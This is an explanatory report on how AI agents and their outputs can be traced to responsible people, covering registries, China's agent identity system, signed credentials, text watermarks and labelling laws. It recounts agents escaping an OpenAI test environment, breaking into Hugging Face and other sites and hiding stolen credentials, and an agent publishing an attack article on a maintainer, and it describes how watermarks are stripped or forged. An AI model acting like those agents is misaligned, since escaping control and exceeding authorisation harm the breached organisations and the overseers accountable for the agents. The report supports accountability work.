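The signal contains an identification number, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. It also gives the location of the pilot's controls, or of the take-off point if the drone uses an add-on device. Anyone nearby can pick it up with a suitable receiver, such as a phone running the right app. It doesn't contain the owner's name, but the FAA can match the number to its registration records and give the name to the police.

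This is a good compromise for a neighbour annoyed by a drone. She can record its number and report it, but she can't look up the pilot's name and address. The broadcast may still show her where the pilot is standing, so the pilot has less privacy than this suggests. A drone pilot challenged the rule as an unreasonable search, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022.

The system worked less well for the police. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2024 that the police forces it had contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was developing a way for them to look up registration details directly, but had no timetable for releasing it. A registry for agents could fail in the same way if it collected accurate names but local police officers and small claims courts had no quick way to request them.

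The FAA also doesn't require drones to sign their broadcasts cryptographically, so someone with cheap radio equipment can imitate another drone's signal. In this respect, the identification number is more like a browser's user-agent string than an ANS certificate.

### Straw owners and neglected entries

| System in use | The identifier leads to | Who can find a name | How long an entry lasts without renewal |
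|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A domain | The registrar, or anyone if the owner is public | Until the certificate or the domain expires |
| vLEI | An organisation | Anyone | One year for the underlying LEI |
| ERC-8004 | A wallet | Possibly a cryptocurrency exchange | Indefinitely |
| Remote ID | A registered drone | The FAA, and police through the FAA | Three years |

None of these systems reliably detects a straw owner. A shell company can get a genuine LEI, and the public record may identify its parent company but doesn't name the people who ultimately own it. A-corps would do better in principle. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says that their founders would have to disclose the real owners and publicly record any change. However, somebody would have to check those statements, and American policy has moved away from disclosure. In March 2025 the Treasury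 stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to the federal government.

Blycha and colleagues' proposal has the same difficulty, because a shell company is also a legal person. A record of who approved each owner would help too.

Neglected entries are easier to handle. ANS certificates expire, and the authority revokes a registration if the domain stays unreachable. The LEI database marks a code as lapsed if the organisation doesn't renew it. ERC-8004 has no comparable deadline, which helps explain why so many empty entries remain. Xiong and colleagues found that most owners who added a missing file did so within a day of registration. A registry could therefore remove entries still empty after a month and lose very few real agents.

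Removing an entry from the active list shouldn't erase its history. If the pump firm let its registration lapse in June, the supplier might still need to prove in September who was responsible for an order in May. A permanent log makes this possible. The firm would also have to shut the agent down, since an expired certificate doesn't stop the software from running.

### Agents from abroad and agents that never register

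The LEI works better across borders than the other systems, because organisations in most countries can get one and the database has the same format everywhere. If the pump firm were in Brazil, a supplier in Ohio could still find its legal name in seconds. Collecting the money would be harder, because the supplier might need a Brazilian court to enforce an American judgment.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's A-corp registrations if those registrations meet minimum standards, much as they already recognise foreign companies. A country with lax checks could attract operators, so the standards would have to cover how registries check owners. Countries may also prefer their own systems, and China is developing one. The FAA's drone rule makes cross-border registration look easier than it is for agents, because a foreign drone has to be in American airspace before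 the rule applies to it, whereas an agent can place an order in Ohio from a server anywhere.

The comparison with drones is weakest for agents that never register. A police officer can see a drone without Remote ID and may be able to follow it back to its pilot, but an unregistered agent can pass as a human customer. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal would put no new identification duties on people who act for themselves. That limit is reasonable, but it gives agents an easy way to avoid registration by posing as people.

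They also argue that unregistered agents would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers with legal standing. This might stop an agent acting entirely for itself, but not MJ Rathbun's operator, who could rent a server as an ordinary human customer or run the agent on a home computer. A duty to register works better where somebody already checks identities, such as at a bank.

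Some unregistered agents will belong to honest companies that don't know about them. Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations already have agents in use without official approval. Suppose the pump firm registers its purchasing agent, but the storekeeper finds it slow and asks an assistant on her phone to order the seals. No registry would list that assistant. But if it used the firm's existing account with the supplier, the supplier would still know to bill the firm.

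## China's national identity system for agents

Domain names and company codes are little help in tracing an agent that belongs to a private person, such as the seal buyer with the rented locker. The builders of a national system in China want to make such a buyer traceable without revealing the buyer's identity to the supplier.

The system's builders describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, published in July 2026, before the planned launch. The first author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors work for public bodies involved in the system, including the State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to China's economic planning agency. Outsiders can't reproduce the system, so most of what follows relies on the builders' own account, although they are unusually frank about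 its weaknesses.

### Linking Lin to her agent

Suppose the buyer is Lin, who restores old pumps at home in Chengdu. She would link her agent to herself in five steps:

1. Lin opens SIC's app, which passes her to an identity service at the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The service checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The service tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her. SIC always gets the same number for Lin, but any other organisation would get a different one.
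3. SIC issues her an identifier that doesn't contain her name, which SIC never learns.
4. She installs SIC's connector, a small program, on the computer where her agent runs. The agent has its own pair of keys, and she registers the public key with SIC.
5. SIC issues a credential that links this key to her identifier. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

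The ministry checks Lin only once, no matter how many agents she links later. For a company, the state's register of organisations takes the ministry's place. The pump firm would gain little from the anonymity, since company details are mostly public.

The ministry's service isn't specific to agents. Its legal basis is *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), an order from the ministry (公安部) that has been in force since July 2025. The order lets people prove their identity online with a code of letters and digits that doesn't show who they are.

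When Lin's agent orders seals, the supplier's website can require proof that the agent acts for a verified person. The connector makes a new proof from the credential, and the website checks it and keeps a copy. The supplier learns the agent's address but not Lin's name or reference number.

### Tracing an order back to Lin

If the agent orders forty boxes on credit and nobody pays, the supplier can't look Lin up, so it has to take its record to the police or a court.

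The authority first orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, then orders the ministry's identity service to say whose number it is. Only the authority sees both answers, so even after the trace, SIC doesn't know Lin's name and the identity service doesn't know which agent she ran.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Lin's name and reference number | Her agents |
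| SIC | Her reference number and identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to Lin |
| Supplier | Proof that the agent made the call | Her name and reference number |

This is a form of identity escrow, in which a third party holds someone's identity and reveals it only under set conditions. A common objection to escrow is that a single store of secrets attracts thieves. Splitting the record answers that well, because SIC holds the agents and the identity service holds the names, so breaking into only one of them wouldn't reveal who is behind an agent. The builders concede that the split doesn't answer another objection, that creating a way to unmask people makes unmasking them seem normal.

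They also concede that victims can't identify anyone without official help. A supplier that has lost a few hundred dollars may effectively have no remedy unless the authorities offer a quick procedure for small claims. A rule like Europe's one-month rule for distributors would suit such a supplier much better.

### Four kinds of accountability

The builders defend this arrangement by comparing four ideas of what makes an agent accountable:

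| Basis | How it works | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Operators or the public watch what agents do | Watching an agent doesn't establish who is legally responsible |
| Reputation | Agents build up a public record | A bad record doesn't compensate the victim |
| Prevention | Limits and permissions block harmful actions | Some harm always gets through |
| Attribution | A legal procedure leads from an action to a legal person | Enough to support a legal remedy |

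They argue that the first three are useful but only attribution has legal force. Shambaugh's experience supports this, since he could read everything MJ Rathbun published but had nobody to sue.

The claim is too strong when a victim only wants money. If Lin had to leave a deposit before her agent could buy on credit, the supplier could collect from the deposit without learning her name. Similarly, under maritime law, a creditor can often have a ship seized and sold without first finding its owner. But a deposit covers losses only up to its own size, and to stop harassment, a court needs someone it can order to stop.

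The Chinese design also weakens two of the alternatives. If a shop bans Lin's agent, she can link a new one and come back with a clean record. SIC can use her reference number to block all her agents at once, and the block takes effect the next time one of them has to show proof. But SIC is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, so the shop can't ask directly. The builders call this power a kill switch and say that nobody has settled which agencies may use it or how Lin could appeal.

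### Recording sessions, calls or messages

The builders also had to decide how often an agent should prove its link to a person. They consider three levels:

- **Each session.** The agent shows proof once, when it connects. The supplier could prove that Lin's agent visited on Thursday, but would need its own logs to show that the agent ordered anything.
- **Each call.** The agent shows proof with each request that requires it, including the one that places the order.
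- **Each message.** The agent also signs every message, so the supplier could prove what it asked about box sizes before it ordered.

One proof a month reveals little about Lin. More frequent records are better evidence, but a year of signed messages might show what she is repairing, what she can afford and when she is away from home, and a court could demand all of them. Her agent also has the same address everywhere, so businesses could combine their records of it, as they could with any lasting agent ID.

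The builders chose to record each call, but only at services that require proof. This seems a good compromise because Lin's agent could compare prices at shops that don't require it and identify itself only when it buys.

A proof that accompanies a call doesn't necessarily cover the contents of the order. The minimum signature in Web Bot Auth had the same weakness. Lin's agent can sign the order with its private key, and a supplier of custom-cut seals should insist on this. The builders had not yet confirmed whether agents would routinely sign message contents.

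The system records nothing when an agent causes harm without showing a proof or signing anything. If MJ Rathbun's operator had linked the agent to their identity, a proof shown to GitHub would have helped Shambaugh, but an unsigned article on the agent's own website would not have.

### Both agencies answer to the same state

The split between SIC and the ministry depends on rules and separate organisations, not on cryptography, so no technical barrier stops either from answering an improper request. The builders say that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both and identify anyone in the system.

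They argue that the split at least forces an official to make two demands and leave two sets of records. This protects Lin against a curious employee at SIC, but much less against the police, whose own ministry already holds the names. A detective who got her reference number from SIC would only need someone in that ministry to match it to her name. Internal rules may keep the identity service separate from investigators, but Lin can't check whether they do.

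Abuse would also be hard to discover afterwards. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, because whoever did so would learn which person owned which agent. The system also doesn't notify Lin that someone has identified her. The builders say the system still needs an independent overseer, regular reviews of who may request a trace, and published totals.

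Their test for identity escrow is whether courts credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing. Where courts do not, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here." They decline to say whether China passes, saying this requires a legal analysis outside their expertise. It is hard to see how China could pass in police investigations, since Chinese police can approve most of their own searches without a judge.

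### Shared keys and straw owners

If Lin's agent starts a sub-agent through the same connector, the sub-agent uses the same keys, so the supplier's evidence would be identical whichever of them ordered the forty boxes. That evidence is enough to bill Lin, but not to find out which program made the mistake or to shut down only that one.

SIC can connect Lin's agents even if they have separate keys, because they all share her reference number. It could therefore compile a profile of everything she has linked, and would need only one answer from the ministry to add her name. The builders leave open whether to give each agent a different number, which would prevent this but make it harder to block or trace all her agents together.

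Checking each person only once also helps fraudsters. A fraudster could pay a student to scan his face, then link any number of agents in the student's name, and a trace would correctly lead to the student. The builders expect a black market in verified people, because other real-name systems have produced one. Repeating the face scan for every agent would make straw owners more expensive to hire, but it would annoy everyone else. Face scans also fail for some honest people, who would then be unable to link an agent.

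### Identity wallets and several keyholders

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares the Chinese design with two others. The first is a digital wallet that the user controls, such as the one planned under European Union rules. Lin would keep her credentials on her phone and decide which facts to show each business.

The builders object that Lin could choose to show nothing, and that a wallet has no built-in way to identify her later if she refuses to cooperate. But the supplier could refuse to sell on credit until she showed her name, and would then know whom to bill without going to court. So the wallet is better for this supplier, but Lin is better off with the Chinese system if she doesn't want every shop to know her name.

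The European wallet also has a privacy flaw. In its current design, a credential contains the same signature from its issuer every time Lin shows it. If a shop passed that signature to the issuer, the issuer could recognise her. European law forbids such tracking without her permission, but the design doesn't prevent it.

In the second alternative, several organisations hold parts of a cryptographic key, and a minimum number must cooperate to unmask someone. If any three of five keyholders are enough, two corrupt ones could not identify Lin, even under orders, and a lawful trace would still be possible if two lost their parts. The builders admit that this resists abuse better than their own system.

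They chose the split between agencies partly because the ministry's service already worked that way, and a shared key would have required rebuilding it. They also point out that such keys would be difficult to manage nationally and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. Lin would gain little if all five keyholders worked for the government. Giving three of the keys to outside organisations would help much more, because officials could not then unmask anyone on their own.

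The builders' rule for choosing between escrow and wallets is to ask whether businesses or the state poses the greater threat to the people who run agents. The question is useful, but one national system has to serve people for whom the answer differs. Lin may mostly want to avoid advertisers, while a journalist whose agent collects records about local officials has more to fear from the police.

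The system would also be difficult to use abroad. A supplier in Ohio that sold to Lin's agent would need a Chinese authority to trace Lin, and no agreement exists for recognising agent identities across borders. The builders predict that countries with independent courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that dealings between agents will split into the same two groups of countries.

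### The GB/Z 185 standards

China published a separate set of national standards for agents in June 2026. The seven documents, numbered GB/Z 185, cover how agents identify themselves, describe what they can do, find one another, work together and use tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that officials gave weak traceability as one reason for writing them.

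The second document defines an identity code for agents. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), the code is hierarchical, each code belongs to one agent, and registration companies assign it after checking the agent. These companies also open an account for the agent, issue its credentials and can later suspend or revoke them. Two agents are supposed to check each other's identity before working together.

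The ministry's explanation does not list the fields in the code, so it is unclear whether they include the operator. Hierarchical codes often begin with an identifier for the organisation that issued them, as a telephone number begins with a country code. If this code does too, the seal supplier could at least tell which registration company to ask about an agent. The explanation also omits what that company checks about the owner, which would determine whether the supplier could get a name.

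The "Z" in GB/Z marks the standards as guidance, which companies may ignore, although news reports made them sound compulsory. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cited state television as describing a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Registration companies had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. That number is small for a country where a single company could run thousands of agents.

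### A missed launch date, or a quiet one

The builders planned to open their own system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. No launch announcement seems to have appeared by early December, though the system may have opened quietly or to a few invited users.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial of a separate identity network for agents and invited outside organisations to join, 证券时报 reported on 9 October in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. China therefore has at least three official efforts to identify agents. It isn't clear how they will work together, and a supplier might have to check all of them.

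The builders have promised to publish results after the launch, including how often authorities trace someone, though government secrecy rules may limit what they can release. They said in advance that zero traces could mean that the system deters abuse, that it is new, or that hardly anyone uses it.

Linking an agent to a person was voluntary under Chinese law when the builders wrote, and no rule requiring it seems to have appeared since. In July, the government approved the drafting of a compulsory safety standard for agents that serve the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an account of the plan in the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报, mentions risks such as data leaks and misuse of tools but does not mention identity.

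China could still make linking a legal duty, since it already requires real names behind phone numbers and social media accounts. Large platforms could also make linking compulsory in practice by refusing agents without proof. Until either happens, an operator who expects trouble can leave the agent unlinked. The builders write that a person who never links an agent isn't responsible for it. That may be true of the system's records, but a court could presumably still hold the operator responsible if other evidence identified them.

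## Signed and watermarked outputs

A national ID, a registry entry or a signed web request helps a business that deals with an agent directly. Many other people see only what the agent made, such as an article, a picture or code, so any evidence of its origin has to be in the work. AI companies now use two kinds of evidence: a signed note attached to a file, and a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the content.

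### A signed note in a picture file

Suppose no seal has cracked, but the pump firm's agent uses ChatGPT to make a fake photograph of a cracked one and emails it to the supplier to ask for a refund. The file contains a Content Credential, a signed record in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Part of the credential | In the refund picture |
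|---|---|
| Statements | Generative AI created the picture on Thursday at 10:00 |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the picture file |
| Claim | A list of the statements and the fingerprint, with a hash of each |
| Signature | Made with OpenAI's private key, covering the claim |
| Certificate | Links the matching public key to OpenAI |

The supplier's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If someone had changed the time or retouched the crack, a hash would not match. If the agent crops the picture in Photoshop, Photoshop can add a second claim that records the crop and refers to the first credential. The supplier can then trace the edits back to ChatGPT, as long as every program used supports the standard.

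Anyone can generate a key and a certificate, so the software also needs a list of signers to trust. According to imgkey, an unofficial guide to the C2PA standard, the specification leaves the choice of signers to a separate trust list. A careless certificate issuer on that list could therefore cause the kind of trouble that DigiNotar caused for web browsers.

The credential gives the supplier a good reason to refuse the refund, but it doesn't show who asked for the picture. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that the credential on a video from OpenAI's Sora contained the words "Issued by OpenAI". A credential signed by a newspaper is more useful for tracing, because the newspaper is usually responsible for what it publishes.

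The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has designed an addition, *Identity Assertion*, that would let an operator sign too. A named person or organisation signs chosen statements in the credential, separately from the software that made the file. If the pump firm signed every picture its agent sent, the supplier would know whom to hold responsible for a fake. But signing is optional, and an operator who expected trouble would not do it.

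Attaching a name to a file can also endanger people, such as someone who films police violence and cleans up the footage with an AI tool. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, objected that a draft of the EU's code on marking AI content didn't address privacy in its rules on signed metadata.

### Counting green words

When someone copies text from a web page, they leave behind any note attached to it. A watermark stays with the text because it is a pattern in the choice of words.

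The best-known early method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, its software combines a secret key with the word or words just before it and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely. The split changes constantly, so a reader doesn't notice any favourite words. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

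Someone with the key can recreate each split and count the green words. If a text has T words, G of them green, and green lists contain a fraction g of the vocabulary, the test is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words, 80 of them green, and each green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about 50 green words, so the text has 30 extra. The typical variation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9.

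The usual bell-curve approximation gives an unmarked text about a one in two million chance of scoring that high. The exact calculation gives about one in 450,000, so the approximation makes the test look more reliable than it is. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found in experiments that the test flagged unmarked text more often than the theory predicted. A platform that checked ten million human-written posts at this threshold should expect about 22 false alarms, rather than the five that the approximation predicts.

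A text of only 40 words with the same share of green words scores about 2.2, which unwatermarked text reaches by chance too often to support an accusation.

### SynthID and the watermarks now in use

The green-list method changes how often the model picks each word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, largely avoids this by running a small tournament for each word. The model draws several candidates at their usual probabilities. Each candidate gets a score that looks random but is determined by the secret key and the preceding words, and higher scorers advance until one is left. Over many sentences, each word still appears about as often as it would without the watermark, but someone with the key can see that the chosen words have unusually high scores.

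According to Techyes (2024), Google announced SynthID in August 2023 and made the text version available to other developers in October 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. In October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU. Claude models launched since 2 August use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists nineteen watermarked models, including many older ones.

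A watermark is weak evidence about who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases could be marked even if press officers wrote the drafts themselves and used Claude only to clean them up. A light proofread might not leave enough of Claude's words for the watermark to be detectable, but a translation would, since Claude chooses every word.

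Outsiders can't easily test for a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 copy out sentences that ended in a number and then choose one of four fruits. The watermark makes some words more likely depending on the words before them, so changing the number should shift the choice of fruit. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark, although Anthropic says the model has one.

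A redesigned test found a large shift, but Claude refused 44% of the requests, and the pattern of refusals broke rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unwatermarked model from another company also showed a shift that large, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive. However, one of two related Claude models showed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking them, which is fairly good evidence that the test detected the watermark.

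For now, anyone who wants a reliable answer has to ask the company that holds the key. Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other groups. A reporter could probably have a suspicious article checked, but the seal supplier might not qualify.

### From a watermark to an account

For tracing, the watermark is most useful for showing which model company to ask. Shambaugh didn't know which company's model had written the article about him, which appeared six months before Anthropic began watermarking. If an agent published the same 1,100-word article today using a Claude model with watermarking, Anthropic could probably detect the watermark. A court could then order the company to search its records for the article and name the account that generated it.

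That search could still fail. Anthropic's watermark also appears in text from Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the mark might lead to Anthropic when Amazon has the customer's details. The records might also be missing, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes logging of outputs optional and requires companies that do it to delete the logs once they have served their purpose. An operator who runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks the words, and can leave the watermark out.

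Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls the green-list method "zero-bit" because its watermark also carries no message beyond its own presence. A watermark would have to carry an identifying number for anyone to use it to trace an output to an account.

The simplest way to do this with green lists is to give each customer a different secret key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a million customers, however, the 200-word text above would match about two innocent people by chance, on average. For an 800-word text with the same share of green words, z rises to 9.8, and a chance match with any of the million keys becomes extremely unlikely. Other methods encode a number in the pattern, and 30 binary digits are enough for a billion accounts. These methods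 also need longer texts, since each digit requires its own evidence.

A number like this would have helped Shambaugh more than any label saying AI wrote the article. But it would also let an AI company identify the author of a leaked memo from a few paragraphs, if the author had used its model to tidy them. That risk is too great to build the number into everyone's private writing, unless only a court can order it matched to a name. A company could start with agents that publish text or send it to strangers, where the case for tracing is strongest.

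### Code that an agent submits

Watermarks work badly in code because replacing one term with another often breaks the program. Anthropic says its mark mostly has room in places such as comments. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) also exclude source code from the EU's marking duty. Under those guidelines, the article about Shambaugh would need a mark if a covered system wrote it, but the code he rejected would not.

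Most programmers use Git, which saves each set of changes as a "commit" with an author's name and email address, but anyone can type any name there. A signed commit adds a digital signature, and GitHub displays a "Verified" badge if the key belongs to the account with that email address. This would stop a stranger from submitting code as Shambaugh, but it would not have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, because the badge would have led only to the crabby-rathbun account, which was already public.

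Some coding agents also add a co-author line to the commit. Claude Code, for example, normally credits Claude, so maintainers know to expect AI-written code. But the line is ordinary text that an operator can turn off and anyone can type by hand, so, like Comet's user-agent string, it identifies the software without proving anything.

The Linux kernel project has a better rule for tracing responsibility. Contributors must add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and the project doesn't let AI agents add it. A human has to review the code, sign off on it and take responsibility for it. The line is also only text, but maintainers can refuse code from someone they don't know, as matplotlib's maintainers did.

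### What happens to the marks online

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora to eight social platforms, and all eight removed its Content Credential. Only YouTube labeled the video, with a notice inside the description that read "Altered or synthetic content". The test used a single clip, but removal by every platform suggests a general problem.

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, tested whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, in 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. A second audit in 2026, with more than 200 images and videos, found some improvement:

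| Platform | Share of AI content labelled in the second audit |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% |

The platforms weren't responsible for every failure. Indicator found that Meta's own image generator didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, even though Meta helps run C2PA. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, raised a similar concern. Results also depended on the device used to upload the file.

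Watermarks survive some of the changes that destroy credentials. OpenAI uses both because a screenshot or format change can remove the credential but leave the SynthID watermark in the picture. But watermarks can be removed too. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite eliminates its text watermark, and University of Waterloo researchers showed in 2025 that one general method could defeat several kinds of image watermark without the secret key.

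Forgery is more worrying for tracing. Desyatirikov cites research on "watermark stealing", in which an attacker studies a model's output to learn its watermark pattern. If they succeeded, they could add the mark to text the model never generated. Today that would mostly embarrass the model's maker, but if watermarks carried account numbers, a forger could frame a customer. Investigators should look for the text in the maker's logs before they accuse anyone.

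### Whom the labelling laws require a mark to name

| Law | Applies from | Whom the hidden mark must name |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | The AI service, by name or code |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | The AI company |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Nobody |

None of these laws requires the mark to name the operator or user. China's measures come closest to making that person traceable. An AI service must put its name or code in a file's metadata, along with a reference number for the content. In many cases, it must also add a visible label. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the service can provide one, but it must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. With the reference number and that record, the police could probably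 find the user.

California's law covers companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Images, video and audio from these systems must contain a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. Text is exempt, so the law would not have applied to the article about Shambaugh. Companies must also offer a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information detected in a file. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data the platforms detect and may not knowingly remove it. This should prevent much of what The Washington Post found.

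Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. According to Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Companies can follow the Commission's voluntary code, which asks for signed metadata where a file can carry it and a watermark in everything except very short text. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code encourages but does not require signatories to include the AI company's name in these marks.

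Users of the AI system must visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest, unless their use is purely personal and non-professional. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, might have been exempt.

Another part of Article 50 is more promising for agents. It requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The Commission interprets this in its guidelines to mean that an agent must disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. The guidelines mention digital identity wallets as a way to make this disclosure verifiable.

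Of the three, this comes closest to naming a responsible party, but its legal basis is uncertain. Article 50 itself mentions only disclosure of the AI, and DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The duty also falls on the company that supplies the agent, which may not know whether its customer typed a real name.

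If the pump firm's agent emailed a salesperson in the EU to order forty boxes of seals, the guidelines would require it to disclose that it was an AI acting for the pump firm. If it sent the same order through a web form that only software processed, it would not have to disclose anything.

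## Tracing an unmarked agent after the Hugging Face intrusion

Agent IDs, signed requests and watermarks help only if somebody marked the agent or its output beforehand. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 had no mark that led to an owner. They had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, but Hugging Face could see only what they did on its own systems.

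Hugging Face shut the intruder out on 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach three days later. Hugging Face had worked out from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agents used. It also couldn't tell whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker ran a downloaded one. It brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

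On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests, which at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the connection emerged on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

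Each of these three matches was weak evidence by itself, but together they left little doubt. Two intruders can steal the same credentials, and an attacker can send traffic through somebody else's server. The outside account belonged to a user whose exposed credentials the agents had found, so an investigator who traced only that account would have accused another victim.

Linking the actions to the right agents took a week and depended partly on luck. OpenAI happened to get an alert, saved the files and called the right company. Identifying the responsible party then took no effort, because OpenAI had trained the models, hosted them and run the test. With the MJ Rathbun agent, by contrast, everyone could see which account had acted but not who owned it.

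### Notices that came months later

OpenAI then looked for other organisations its agents had affected. By 28 July it had found four accounts on four other services that the agents had used during the same incident, and it was notifying the services' owners.

Outsiders found some of the other activity first. In early September, a research group called the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had used a German wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. According to Fortune (2026), about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, so the names are no stronger evidence than Comet's user-agent string was. The timing was better evidence, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI addresses.

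*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how other researchers followed the agents through traces left in public. For example, Vanderbilt University's public visitor statistics recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, with the agents' database queries included in the addresses. Few websites publish such records, so this method will miss a lot of agent activity.

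OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI sends a notice if an agent bypassed security controls or affected a service's availability, even if the agent saw no private information, and it leans towards sending one when unsure. Some notices came late. Agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, OpenAI found this in mid-August, and the agencies heard about it between 10 and 24 September.

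OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records on roughly 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrowed down the cases for human investigators to review. A search this broad makes sense when nobody knows which websites the agents visited. An organisation that detects an agent while it is active can tell the provider what time to check, which makes the search far smaller.

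### A code for the agent to read

The protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?* relies on this. Suppose an agent with a faulty setting emails the seal supplier's sales desk every few minutes to ask for the same quote. The emails come from a free account, and nobody answers requests to stop. Chocron and colleagues would trace the agent like this:

1. The supplier reports the emails to an authorised body, such as a police unit or the email company's abuse team.
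2. That body writes a reply containing a random reference, such as "SQ-58KX-2041-JV", and the supplier sends it.
3. The agent answers at 14:03, so the authorised body asks each participating model provider to search for the reference between 14:00 and 14:06.
4. Each provider searches the text that its models received in those six minutes. If the agent passed the email to a hosted model, the reference is in the log of one session, along with the account that paid for it.
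5. The provider can warn the account holder or suspend the account. It can also give the result to the authorised body, which may use a legal procedure to get the holder's name.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted content a canary. The amount of work depends on how many sessions were active in those six minutes, not on the size of the provider's whole log. The request goes to all providers, so the supplier doesn't need to know which one to ask.

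If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to guess where it will go next, plant the reference there and record when the agent reads it. Guessing is fairly easy if the agent works through a website page by page, and much harder if it picks its targets unpredictably. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the reference, so the attempt produces no result but doesn't incriminate anyone.

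It may not be necessary to plant anything, because any long enough piece of text will do if only one session received it during the search window. The stolen credentials happened to serve roughly this purpose in July, since they turned up in both companies' investigations. The supplier's checkout page probably shows a unique order number too. If the pump firm denied placing the order for forty boxes, that number and the time of the order might be enough to find the session, as long as the agent had sent the page to a hosted model.

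### Signals carried by meaning

An exact reference is easy to lose. Many agents summarise a web page before they pass it to a model, and the summary may leave the reference out. In the paper's tests, references in visible text and file names survived this kind of processing better than those in hidden page data. But an operator who wants to avoid tracing can have another program reword everything before it reaches the hosted model, which will remove the reference.

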